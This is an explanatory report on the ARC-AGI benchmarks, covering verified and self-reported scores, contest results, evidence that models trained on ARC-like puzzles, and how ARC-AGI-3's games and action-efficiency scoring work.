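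Some published scores don't belong in the table because ARC Prize did not verify them. The AI tool directory There's An AI For That lists scores it labels as self-reported: 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March and 85.0% for GPT-5.5 in April. These are plausible given the verified scores around them. The directory also lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 69.2%, close to the 68.8% in the table.

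IntuitionLabs lists two higher scores, 97.9% for a system from Confluence Lab and 95.1% for one that the company Imbue built around Gemini 3.1, but these need more caution because it doesn't say which puzzles either system ran on. Imbue's score is 18 points above the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A harness could produce that gain, but so could running the system on the public puzzles, whose answers anyone can look up. The Decoder pointed out that Poetiq also announced a result with GPT-5.2 before ARC Prize had tested that combination on the semi-private set.

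The verified scores show that the architecture claim also fails for puzzles with several interacting rules. They add no new evidence about the scaling claim, because they all come from reasoning models.

### The contest with limited computing power

Entries in the yearly Kaggle contest run offline on limited hardware. In 2025 each entry had four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards and 12 hours for 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts the computing budget at $50 for 120 puzzles.

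Entrants saw only their semi-private scores during the 2025 contest, and ARC Prize computed the private scores after the deadline. This kept repeated scoring from leaking information about the private tasks, as it had with ARC-AGI-1.

The 2025 winner was NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. It scored 24.03% on the private puzzles at about $0.20 each. Sorokin and Puget generated artificial puzzles by mixing concepts and kept those that passed a check against a formal specification. Vahdati and colleagues give the size of this collection as 103,000 valid puzzles in one passage and 266,000 in another. The team then fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters, which trained further on each hidden puzzle. They combined its answers with those of components based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

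The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. Their network filled in the whole output grid at once instead of cell by cell. Then, for 102 rounds, it erased the parts it had predicted with the least confidence and predicted them again. This is also a refinement loop, but it relies on the network's own confidence, whereas Poetiq's harness runs a program and tests whether it works.

Vahdati and colleagues say NVARC's need for so many artificial puzzles confirms that machine reasoning is "knowledge-bound", a view close to the coverage claim. The result fits that view, but it would be stronger evidence if accompanied by the same system's score without the artificial puzzles.

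On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles, the threshold it had set for the grand prize in 2025. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, or roughly 110 of the 120 puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and confirms that it came from the hidden part of the test. The company Tufa Labs finished second. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the top score in 2026 would win the grand prize even if it fell below 85%, because this was the last contest to use ARC-AGI-2.

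The winning solutions are open source, but neither news report explains how Chen's solver works. Faisal credits the year's results in general to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could describe a hand-built program search, a network that trains on each puzzle, or a mixture of the two. These approaches would have different implications for the architecture claim, so the score alone supports neither side. It does show that a system can solve about nine in ten of these puzzles without a commercial model or a large computing budget at test time. Leaked answers are a much less likely explanation for this score than for a semi-private one, because no company's model had ever received the private puzzles.

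AlexNot, the solver that Case and Danger built without a neural network, is far cheaper than any of these systems. It uses about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035, less than a five-thousandth of what NVARC costs. AlexNot starts with candidate programs and repeatedly changes them, using hand-written pattern matchers for core knowledge to guide which changes it tries. It favors programs that describe the demonstrations most compactly, and keeps many plausible ones at once, ranked by how well they do.

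Case and Danger consider AlexNot's 13.33% comparable to the top three scores of the 2025 contest, where MindsAI placed third with 12.64%. The comparison favors AlexNot, because those teams faced private puzzles, while AlexNot ran on public ones that its developers could study. Still, 16 solved puzzles is well above the noise level and about eight times the score of Wind's program. Removing the puzzles that brute force had solved still left some that symbolic search could solve. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that hybrid systems should make more use of symbolic methods, but they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

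### Did every method lose most of its score?

In their survey, Vahdati and colleagues claim that scores fall by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of system, whether it searches for programs, trains a network or does both. They conclude that all of these systems share "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", the ability to combine known rules in new ways. If they were right, it would seriously undermine the view that o3's success showed general reasoning.

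Here are their figures, with the earlier and later ones from ARC Prize. Beam 1.0 is a model the company Reflection released in October 2026.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% | 18 |
| The ARChitects' 2024 system | 56.0% | 2.5% | 22 |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% | 3.1 |
| Pang | 77.1% | 26.0% | 3.0 |
| Berman | 79.6% | 29.4% | 2.7 |
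| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, newer version | 96.0% | 84.6% | 1.1 |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 1.03 |

The drop shrinks as the ARC-AGI-1 score rises, and a factor of two to three describes only systems that score around 80% on that benchmark. The survey already contained counterexamples to that factor. Gemini 3 Deep Think had lost only 12% of its score and Claude Opus 4.6 only 26%. The survey also stated that the drop "persists but is scale-dependent".

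ARC-AGI-2's longer solutions explain part of the pattern. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that the average solution takes 1.3 steps on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 on ARC-AGI-2, about twice as many. If a solver has a fixed chance of getting each step right, doubling the number of steps squares its score. A solver that scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 would then score 97% on ARC-AGI-2, while one at 89% would fall to 79% and one at 53% to 28%. The gap between the two benchmarks would therefore nearly close as solvers became more reliable at single steps, even if they got no better at combining them.

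GPT-6.2's score is close to that prediction, but the weaker systems fell much further than predicted. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 instead of the predicted 28%. Something besides the number of steps must have made the new puzzles harder for them. Vahdati and colleagues wrote that the number of operations was the only systematic difference between the versions, but that can't be right, because ARC-AGI-2 also has larger grids and puzzle-specific symbols, and ARC Prize had removed the puzzles that brute force could solve. o1-mini had already had trouble with large grids when the rule stayed the same.

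Their remaining argument was that the best models had narrowed the gap mainly by spending more, since contest entries with little computing power still scored 24%. That was reasonable in February 2026, but by the end of the year DeepSeek V4 Flash had scored 61.4% at four cents per puzzle, and Fields Model had reached 91.25% in the offline contest. High spending on each puzzle can't explain either result, though heavy training on similar puzzles could, because the price per puzzle doesn't include the cost of training.

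## Did models generalize or learn the puzzle family?

If a company trained a model on a million generated puzzles, thousands of them about objects that fall, slide or pile up, the falling puzzle could stay hidden and still not be new to the model. The coverage claim, that networks succeed only where their training data densely covers the type of problem, predicts that something like this lies behind the high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Training could help a model with a hidden puzzle in three ways:

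- Leaks: the model met the hidden puzzle itself in training and recalls the answer.
- Public puzzles: the model trained on the published puzzles, which teach the format and the sorts of rules to expect.
- Lookalikes: the model trained on so many generated puzzles that the hidden one closely resembles some of them.

Leaked puzzles probably explain little of the high scores, because the offline winner of 2026 scored 91.25% on private puzzles that no company's model had received. That was only a few points below the best commercial scores on the semi-private puzzles.

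OpenAI trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and *PotARCin* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on them too. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues expected a system's public and hidden scores to differ by less than one point unless it had overfit. But The Decoder reports an analysis by Poetiq in which many language models did significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones. Those models had probably memorized some public answers, which would inflate their public scores but wouldn't solve other puzzles.

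Lookalikes are harder to rule out, because they could raise scores on every hidden set.

### How developers can make lookalikes

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a training loop in which a model generates ARC-style puzzles and trains on its own solutions that pass an automatic check. Because it trains on the reasoning as well as the answers, the model could learn a routine for ARC, such as checking for symmetry, then containers, then gravity. It would then have little left to work out when given a hidden puzzle. ARC Prize believes that the leading models have had this kind of training, but it has no direct evidence of the loop. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) said it could not tell whether the overfitting was incidental or intentional, and was "not precisely sure how much" the overfitting helped.

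Making the puzzles is feasible. RE-ARC is a collection of 400 programs, one for each original training puzzle, and each program can generate unlimited new examples of its puzzle's rule. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 to write similar programs for 609 of the ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles. An audit flagged 22 of these programs (3.6%), compared with 6.75% of RE-ARC's. Three of the 22 needed repair only because the official puzzle contained an error.

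More examples of a known rule don't cover a hidden puzzle with a different rule. Developers need new rules for that, and the BARC and NVARC teams generated those too. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), NVARC trained its network on 3.26 million samples, counting transformed copies, and a later release of the network scored 29.72% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This well-documented case shows that training on millions of lookalike puzzles doesn't guarantee a high score, though a larger model might gain more from the same data.

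### Why a similar hidden set can't settle the question

According to its *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the benchmark's evaluation sets so that a score on one would predict a score on the others. But then whatever prepares a model for the public puzzles is also likely to prepare it for the hidden ones.

Two models could both score 95% on the private set even if one can infer rules of almost any kind and the other has learned only a few hundred operations that ARC's designers like to use, along with the usual ways of combining them. Testing them on a thousand more private puzzles from the same designers wouldn't help distinguish them. Their performance would differ only on puzzles that required operations the second model hadn't learned.

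The calibration matched the sets on how hard people found them, but nobody has measured how much the rules themselves overlap, so the hidden puzzles could be more novel than the matching scores suggest. Still, *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a private set must differ in kind from anything public to test generalization, and ARC Prize designed the third version of its benchmark that way.

### The color code

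ARC Prize's evidence that models have learned its puzzles is an excerpt from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The prompt contained grids of integers and did not mention ARC or any colors, but the model wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC assigns those colors to 3 and 6. Randomly pairing ARC's ten colors with the ten digits would get both right about once in 90 tries, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

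Chollet and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the model's training included a good deal of ARC data, and that seems right. The fragment is good evidence of exposure to the public puzzles but weak evidence that Gemini trained on generated lookalikes. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, usually displayed in these colors, so Gemini could have learned the color code from web pages and programs about ARC. The fragment also does not show that Gemini had seen this particular puzzle before, or that the color names helped, since a rule about a magenta square on green works just as well as a rule about 6s on 3s.

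### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can get a puzzle right with the wrong rule. In the falling puzzle, it might use the rule that colored cells drop and larger digits sink below smaller ones. This rule fits both demonstrations. It also gives the correct test output, because the 8 belongs under the 5 and is also the larger number. The digits are only labels for colors, so swapping the 5 and the 8 in the test input would expose the mistake.

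Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for mistakes of this kind and published the results as *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?*). The group gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 test inputs of ConceptARC, whose simple puzzles each focus on one concept, and asked them to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule was the one the designers intended, an unintended one that still fit the demonstrations, or one that didn't fit them. For comparison, they also judged rules that people had written in the original ConceptARC study.

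The table shows results for one attempt per input. The models read the grids as digits, reasoned at medium effort and could run Python, while people saw colored pictures. The last four columns divide the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule doesn't fit | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
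| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 slightly outscored people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, against 7% for people. The human figure is shaky, because people left nearly a fifth of their rules blank or too unclear to classify. If the unclear rules were like the clear ones, the human share would be about 9%. If they were all bad, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That second case is unlikely, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

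Some of the unintended rules are strange. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the numerical value of their color, and deleting the first two. This rule fit the demonstrations but failed on the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle of the grid. Claude took the digits that appeared least often and returned the second smallest of them, which was correct.

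The models may have used the rules they stated, since the stated rule matched the grid in 92 to 98% of the cases with digits. But when the researchers ran 48 test inputs three times each, a model's rule stayed in the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall share of rules in each category barely changed.

People also could not have used the digits, because they never saw them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts with text, which nobody has tested. With pictures, the models' scores instead understated how often they found the intended rule. For example, o3 stated that rule for 40% of inputs but produced the right grid for only 29%.

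These results are evidence against treating a high ARC score as proof of humanlike abstraction, which was the study's target. They are weaker evidence on the coverage claim. Gemini is unlikely to have recalled its size-and-color sorting rule from a training puzzle. It more likely made up the rule to fit the demonstrations, which is a form of adaptation, though not the form the designers intended.

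### Replacing the digits with symbols

Beger and colleagues also ran a small test of whether a model depends on ARC's usual digits. They replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark, and so on, leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2, at medium effort, attempted the public evaluation puzzles twice in each format:

| Set | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
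| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The average loss was 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfit to the digits by training on ARC. Overfitting is probably part of the explanation, but grids of punctuation marks are rare in any kind of text, and a model may split them into tokens less cleanly than digits, so a model that had never seen ARC might lose points too. Reassigning the ten digits to different colors would be a better test, because it changes the color code but keeps the familiar characters.

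GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score and about two-thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score in a format it can hardly have practiced, which may be more important than the drop.

### New puzzles on old concepts

The most direct way to test for familiarity is to write new puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that makes puzzles by combining a layout of objects, a selector that picks out some of them, and an action to perform on those. The selector "objects inside a rectangle" and the action "recolor green" make one puzzle, and changing the selector to "objects above a line" makes another. They produced 100 puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, checked all 1,600 by hand, and gave each puzzle three demonstrations and ten test inputs.

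Eight open-weight reasoning models averaged 54.4% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31.2% on the new puzzles. Familiarity with the original puzzles could explain some of the drop, but so could difficulty, because the tasks also differ. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the solver usually has to draw the count as stripes over the input grid, while most of the original ones required a separate bar.

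The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the new test grids right. It could not have memorized the puzzles, because they didn't exist when it trained, although their parts were familiar. It solved at least one of the ten test inputs in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues take this to mean that models often fail to apply a rule consistently. But requiring ten perfect grids is severe, because a solver that knew every rule but had a 10% chance of slipping on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The main results include no human scores to show how often people slip.

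An experiment with VARC, the small network that treats grids as images, supports the coverage claim more clearly. Trained from scratch on three demonstrations per puzzle, VARC got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 demonstrations per puzzle it got 77.4%, more than any of the reasoning models scored with three. The network and the test grids were the same, so the extra examples caused the improvement. This is limited evidence, though, because VARC had no pretraining and people would also find a rule easier to learn from 24 examples than from three.

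Mondorf and colleagues found evidence for the other side in Qwen's internal activity, which they recorded just after the model had read a puzzle's third demonstration. They measured how often the activity for one puzzle, such as one about recoloring objects, was closer to that for another recoloring puzzle than to that for a different kind of puzzle, such as one about moving objects. Chance would give 50%. In one of the later layers the figure was 73.4%, and it was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. Comparing puzzles by visual features alone gave about 60%.

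Qwen groups puzzles by what has to be done, even when the scenes and the exact rules differ. Storing each puzzle separately would not explain this grouping. The researchers caution that they haven't shown the model uses the grouping to find its answers. Qwen may also have learned these categories by training on ARC-like puzzles, in which case they are real abstractions but apply only within that puzzle family.

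### Other uses of the same rule

Someone who understands the falling puzzle should be able to do more with its rule than fill in one grid. *PotARCin* tests models on five other uses of each puzzle's rule, across the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. The model has to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, create a new pair, repair a broken pair, and work backward from an output to a possible input.

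GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84 and 89% of the puzzles in the usual format, and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, solved 63% and 73%. All five did much worse when they had to pass every extra test, scoring between 21 and 58%. On 50 new handmade puzzles that the researchers had not made public, they scored between 1 and 8%.

Much of the steep fall in those last figures comes from requiring a solver to pass every test. A solver that passed each of five independent tests 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. To check how much the variety of tests mattered, the researchers used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and one test repeated five times did so in 20.2%, so most of the failures came from ordinary unreliability. In two full runs on the 400 puzzles,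 GPT-5.4 passed every test on 185 puzzles in the first and 188 in the second, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both.

Other reasons for caution are that most of the models ran at low reasoning effort and that the new puzzles were probably harder than the old ones. People never took the five tests, so there is no human score to compare with. *PotARCin* also shows that the models had often found the right rule and then failed to follow it. When a model had written a correct program for an old puzzle but got another question about it wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time.

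### How good are the replies?

The best reply to the lookalike account comes from ARC's designers, Chollet and colleagues, who write that every puzzle follows a different underlying logic, which the solver has to discover independently. If so, lookalikes would contain the hidden rules only by coincidence, however many there were.

A skeptic can answer that a new rule may be a new combination of old parts. Mondorf and colleagues' generator makes this plausible, since its stock of layouts, selectors and actions was enough to reproduce every puzzle in ConceptARC. A training set could cover all the parts but not all the combinations. But people also use core knowledge this way, combining known parts to explain new demonstrations. If any recombination counts as covered, the coverage claim puts few limits on what networks can do.

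Defenders also point out that people bring a lifetime of practice. A four-year-old has already watched thousands of things fall. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that models rely on what they absorbed from terabytes of Python code, which fits badly with a test of core knowledge. It seems inconsistent to count this against the models but ignore the child's experience. Training on puzzles that resemble ARC's is different, because it would give a model practice for the test itself, while the people in ARC Prize's human tests drew on everyday experience.

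A model that knows the puzzle format still has to solve each puzzle, just as experienced crossword solvers who know the conventions still have to solve each clue. The color code is therefore not evidence of cheating, but the symbol test suggests that knowing the format can raise a score by up to 14 points.

Marcus's 2018 version of the coverage claim, that new answers must fall between known ones, is hard to maintain unless "between" is read very loosely. Models solve many new puzzles whose rules they had to work out. ARC Prize's weaker version, that models need sufficient knowledge of a domain and a way to check their answers, fits all of these results. This is partly because nobody has defined "sufficient" independently of success, so a high score can always be taken as evidence that the knowledge was there.

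### Which results cover the newest models

None of these studies tested GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, the models that led both benchmarks in November 2026.

| Finding | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Use of ARC's color code without being given it | Gemini 3 Deep Think (late 2025) |
| Unintended rules behind correct grids | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) |
| Lower scores with symbols | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
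| Failures on other uses of a rule | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) |
| Lower scores on new ConceptARC-style puzzles | Open-weight models such as Qwen3.5-27B (2026) |

Of the earlier results, only the drop on freshly written puzzles appeared again in two separate studies of 2026 models, *PotARCin* and *ConceptARC at Scale*. Neither study repeated the symbol test or sorted rules by hand. The closest thing to a later check on models' habits is ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which found that both models mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew.

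Some of these weaknesses have probably shrunk since. A model that passed each of *PotARCin*'s five tests 98% of the time would pass all five on about 90% of the puzzles, even if the tests were independent. Shortcuts may persist longer, because training that rewards correct grids also rewards an unintended rule whenever that rule produces a correct grid.

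## How ARC-AGI-3 is scored and why models first failed

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026, the best models could already solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but none of the four models in the launch table scored above 0.5% on the new version. The new version gives the solver less information. The falling puzzle comes with two demonstrations of its rule, and the solver knows that the answer is a grid. An ARC-AGI-3 game has no demonstrations, so the player has to try actions to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

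### A game without instructions

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and chooses one action. *ARC-AGI-3* lists at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing changes between turns, so reflexes don't matter. According to ARC Prize's documentation, four of the keys roughly correspond to up, down, left and right, while the fifth might rotate an object in one game and select it in another. The player is told which actions a game accepts, but not which of the 4,096 cells respond to a click.

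Each game has a four-character code, because a descriptive name could give away the goal. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) records an agent's first move in what appears to be the game ls20. The agent's harness had guessed that a blue and orange square was the player and that a yellow bar showed the moves left. It suggested pressing an arrow key to check. When the agent pressed up, the square moved five cells, and two cells of the status display changed, which fit both guesses.

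That move revealed nothing about the goal. In ls20, the player has to match the color, shape and rotation of a target and reach it before running out of energy (jyesawtellrickson, *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*). The levels introduce these requirements gradually. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an early version in which level 1 involved only movement and an object that changes the shape of a key. Level 2 added pellets that refill the energy, level 3 added color, and by level 8 the player could see only part of the map.

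Other games have no character to move. In ft09, the player clicks tiles to change them. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbors must match a reference color and which must differ from it. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

The designers limited the games to core knowledge, which here includes simple physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They used no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", but they kept some video game conventions, such as levels and a bar that runs down. Many people are familiar with these, though models' training data also includes a great deal of text about them.

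### Public and hidden games

ARC Prize published 25 games and withheld 110, of which 55 are semi-private and 55 are private. The withheld games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones so that a model could not prepare for them by training on lookalikes of the public games. The designers also tried to keep the games distinct from one another. They asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common.

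An agent can score high on the public games without any intelligence. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) notes that the games are deterministic, so the same actions from the start always have the same results. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard.

The hidden games are both different from the public ones and harder. If a model does well on the public games and badly on the hidden ones, it may have failed to generalize, or the hidden games may have been too difficult for it. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't see the hidden games.

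### From actions to a score

ARC Prize's measure is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level an agent completes, the score compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

```
level score = (baseline actions / agent's actions) squared
game score  = (1 × level 1 + 2 × level 2 + 3 × level 3 + ...)
              divided by (1 + 2 + 3 + ...)
```

An unfinished level scores zero, and the final score is the average over all games. Only actions sent to the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves.

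Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and an agent finishes four of them:

| Level | Actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4 out of a possible 15, or about 27%. The agent lost 33 percentage points by not finishing level 5 and 40 by being slow on levels 3 and 4. If the ratio weren't squared, the agent would have lost 30 points for slowness instead of 40 and scored 37%.

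Real games are longer than this. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. In a seven-level game the weights add up to 28, so a perfect first level is worth only 3.6% of the game's score.

An agent can also earn a little extra for beating the baseline, but the paper gives two different maximum scores for a level. Its equation caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives a maximum of 1.32, while its text gives 1.15. The text appears to be right, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* and *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, also give 1.15. An agent reaches that maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. A separate rule limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, so the agent in the example could not have scored above 10/15, however few actions it used.

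The baseline changed on April 14, 2026, three weeks after the launch. At first it was the number of actions taken by the second-best of about ten first-time players. Since the change, it has been the median number of actions among the people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. If the second-best player took 8 actions and the median player took 10, an agent that took 20 would have scored 16% under the old rule and 25% under the new one.

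ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the revision. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the old baseline impossible to reach. The old rules also capped each level at 100%, so a player who missed the baseline on one level scored below 100% overall, even after beating it on every other level. ARC Prize therefore also raised the cap to 115%. It estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to scores, a small gain for a person but as much as the best model's entire score.

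On the same day, ARC Prize published new versions of 15 public games. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) therefore warns that comparing scores from before and after that date mixes changes in the agents with changes in the games and scoring.

### Objections to squaring the ratio

momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, accused ARC Prize of choosing a metric that guarantees high human scores and punishes anything below them. In momom2's view, squaring the ratio and giving more weight to hard levels make the score informative only when an agent is close to human performance. momom2 also thought the baseline was noisy, and estimated that an average person would score between 40 and 80%.

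ARC Prize squares the ratio mainly because an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half credit, which ARC Prize considers too generous. It also wants to penalize agents that try everything until something works. It says a robotics measure called Success weighted by Path Length inspired the formula, but that measure doesn't square its ratio.

The two sides partly agree about what squaring does. It widens the differences between scores near human level and narrows the differences between scores far below it. An agent that takes four times the baseline number of actions scores 6% on a level, and one that takes five times scores 4%, where a plain ratio would give 25% and 20%. This made the scoring poorly suited to comparing models in the spring of 2026, when all of them were far below human level.

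The models would still have scored low without the squaring. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the ratio for a completed level is at least one fifth. Removing the square would therefore raise a score at most fivefold. A model that scored 0.5% would have scored at most 2.5% with a plain ratio, and at most 12.5% if ARC Prize had ignored efficiency and counted only completed levels, with the same weights.

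The cutoff deserves more criticism than the squaring. ARC Prize introduced it to limit costs and says its effect on scores is negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn less than 4% anyway. But a player has to finish each level to reach the next, so an agent stopped on level 2 never gets to try level 3, where it might have done well with what it had learned.

### The 2025 preview

ARC Prize had good reason to worry about brute force. In the summer of 2025 it ran a 30-day contest with three public games and three hidden ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that 12 entries arrived and that it tested eight on the hidden games. These are four of them:

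| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Network that predicts which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited states, with a small network to rank actions | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of visited states, with no learning | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

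StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, won with a search that was better than random. In the public game vc33, it clicked nearly 350 times with no result before it learned which parts of the screen responded, and then it concentrated on those parts.

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley's entry, Explore It Till You Solve It, didn't use a neural network. It divided each screen into patches of a single color and first clicked the ones that looked most like buttons. It recorded every state it reached and every action it tried there. When it had nothing left to try in one state, it took the shortest known path to a state with an untested action. A bug sometimes trapped it in a loop of resets, but without the bug it solved a median of 16 hidden levels in an eight-hour run.

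Rudakov and colleagues also compared Fluxonian, which used GPT-4.1, with an agent that chose actions at random. With about 4,000 actions per game, the random agent solved six hidden levels and Fluxonian solved five. A difference of one level means little, especially since Fluxonian's result came from a single run. Fluxonian also had the second-highest efficiency score in the contest, so how well the language model did depends on whether one counts levels or actions.

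The results resembled those of the 2020 Kaggle contest, in which search also beat more sophisticated methods. But they support the architecture claim less than the 2020 results did, because the winner's search relied on a neural network that learned as it played. The 12.58% score can't be compared with scores from 2026, because ARC Prize used preliminary human data for the preview and described the scoring as a plain ratio with no squaring.

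ARC Prize concluded that random search could solve some preview games too easily. For the full version, it ran random agents for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the first. Its general limit was one success in 10,000 random attempts at a level. First levels are deliberately easier, and random play beats the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

### Scores at launch

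ARC Prize tested each model with the same short prompt, which told it that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win. It added no tools or harness, a choice that soon became controversial. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores published in March. The revised paper of April 20 gives different ones, also labeled as scores at release:

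| Model | Reported in March | Revised paper, April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The easier baseline could explain why three of the scores rose, but not why GPT-5.4's fell, because a more generous rule never lowers the score of the same run. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but rounding may have contributed, since all four April figures end in zero. The order of the models also changed, with Opus moving from third to first, so these scores don't show which model was best.

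If the hidden games have about seven levels each, a model would score 0.5% by finishing the first level of about eight of the 55 games at the baseline pace and completing nothing else. Since the first level serves as a tutorial, the models had learned very little about most of the games.

### What 160 replays showed

Later that spring, ARC Prize tested two newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5's run cost about $10,000.

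For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the two models playing public games, along with their written reasoning. It wrote out a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy. People then checked the findings. The study describes three kinds of failure.

In the most common failure, the model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its fourth move, Opus had found that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth, that another poured paint. It never combined the two to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

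The models also mistook new games for old ones. They compared the new games to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many others, then wasted actions testing the old games' rules. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout, with "bricks at the top and a paddle", and scored zero on ls20 too.

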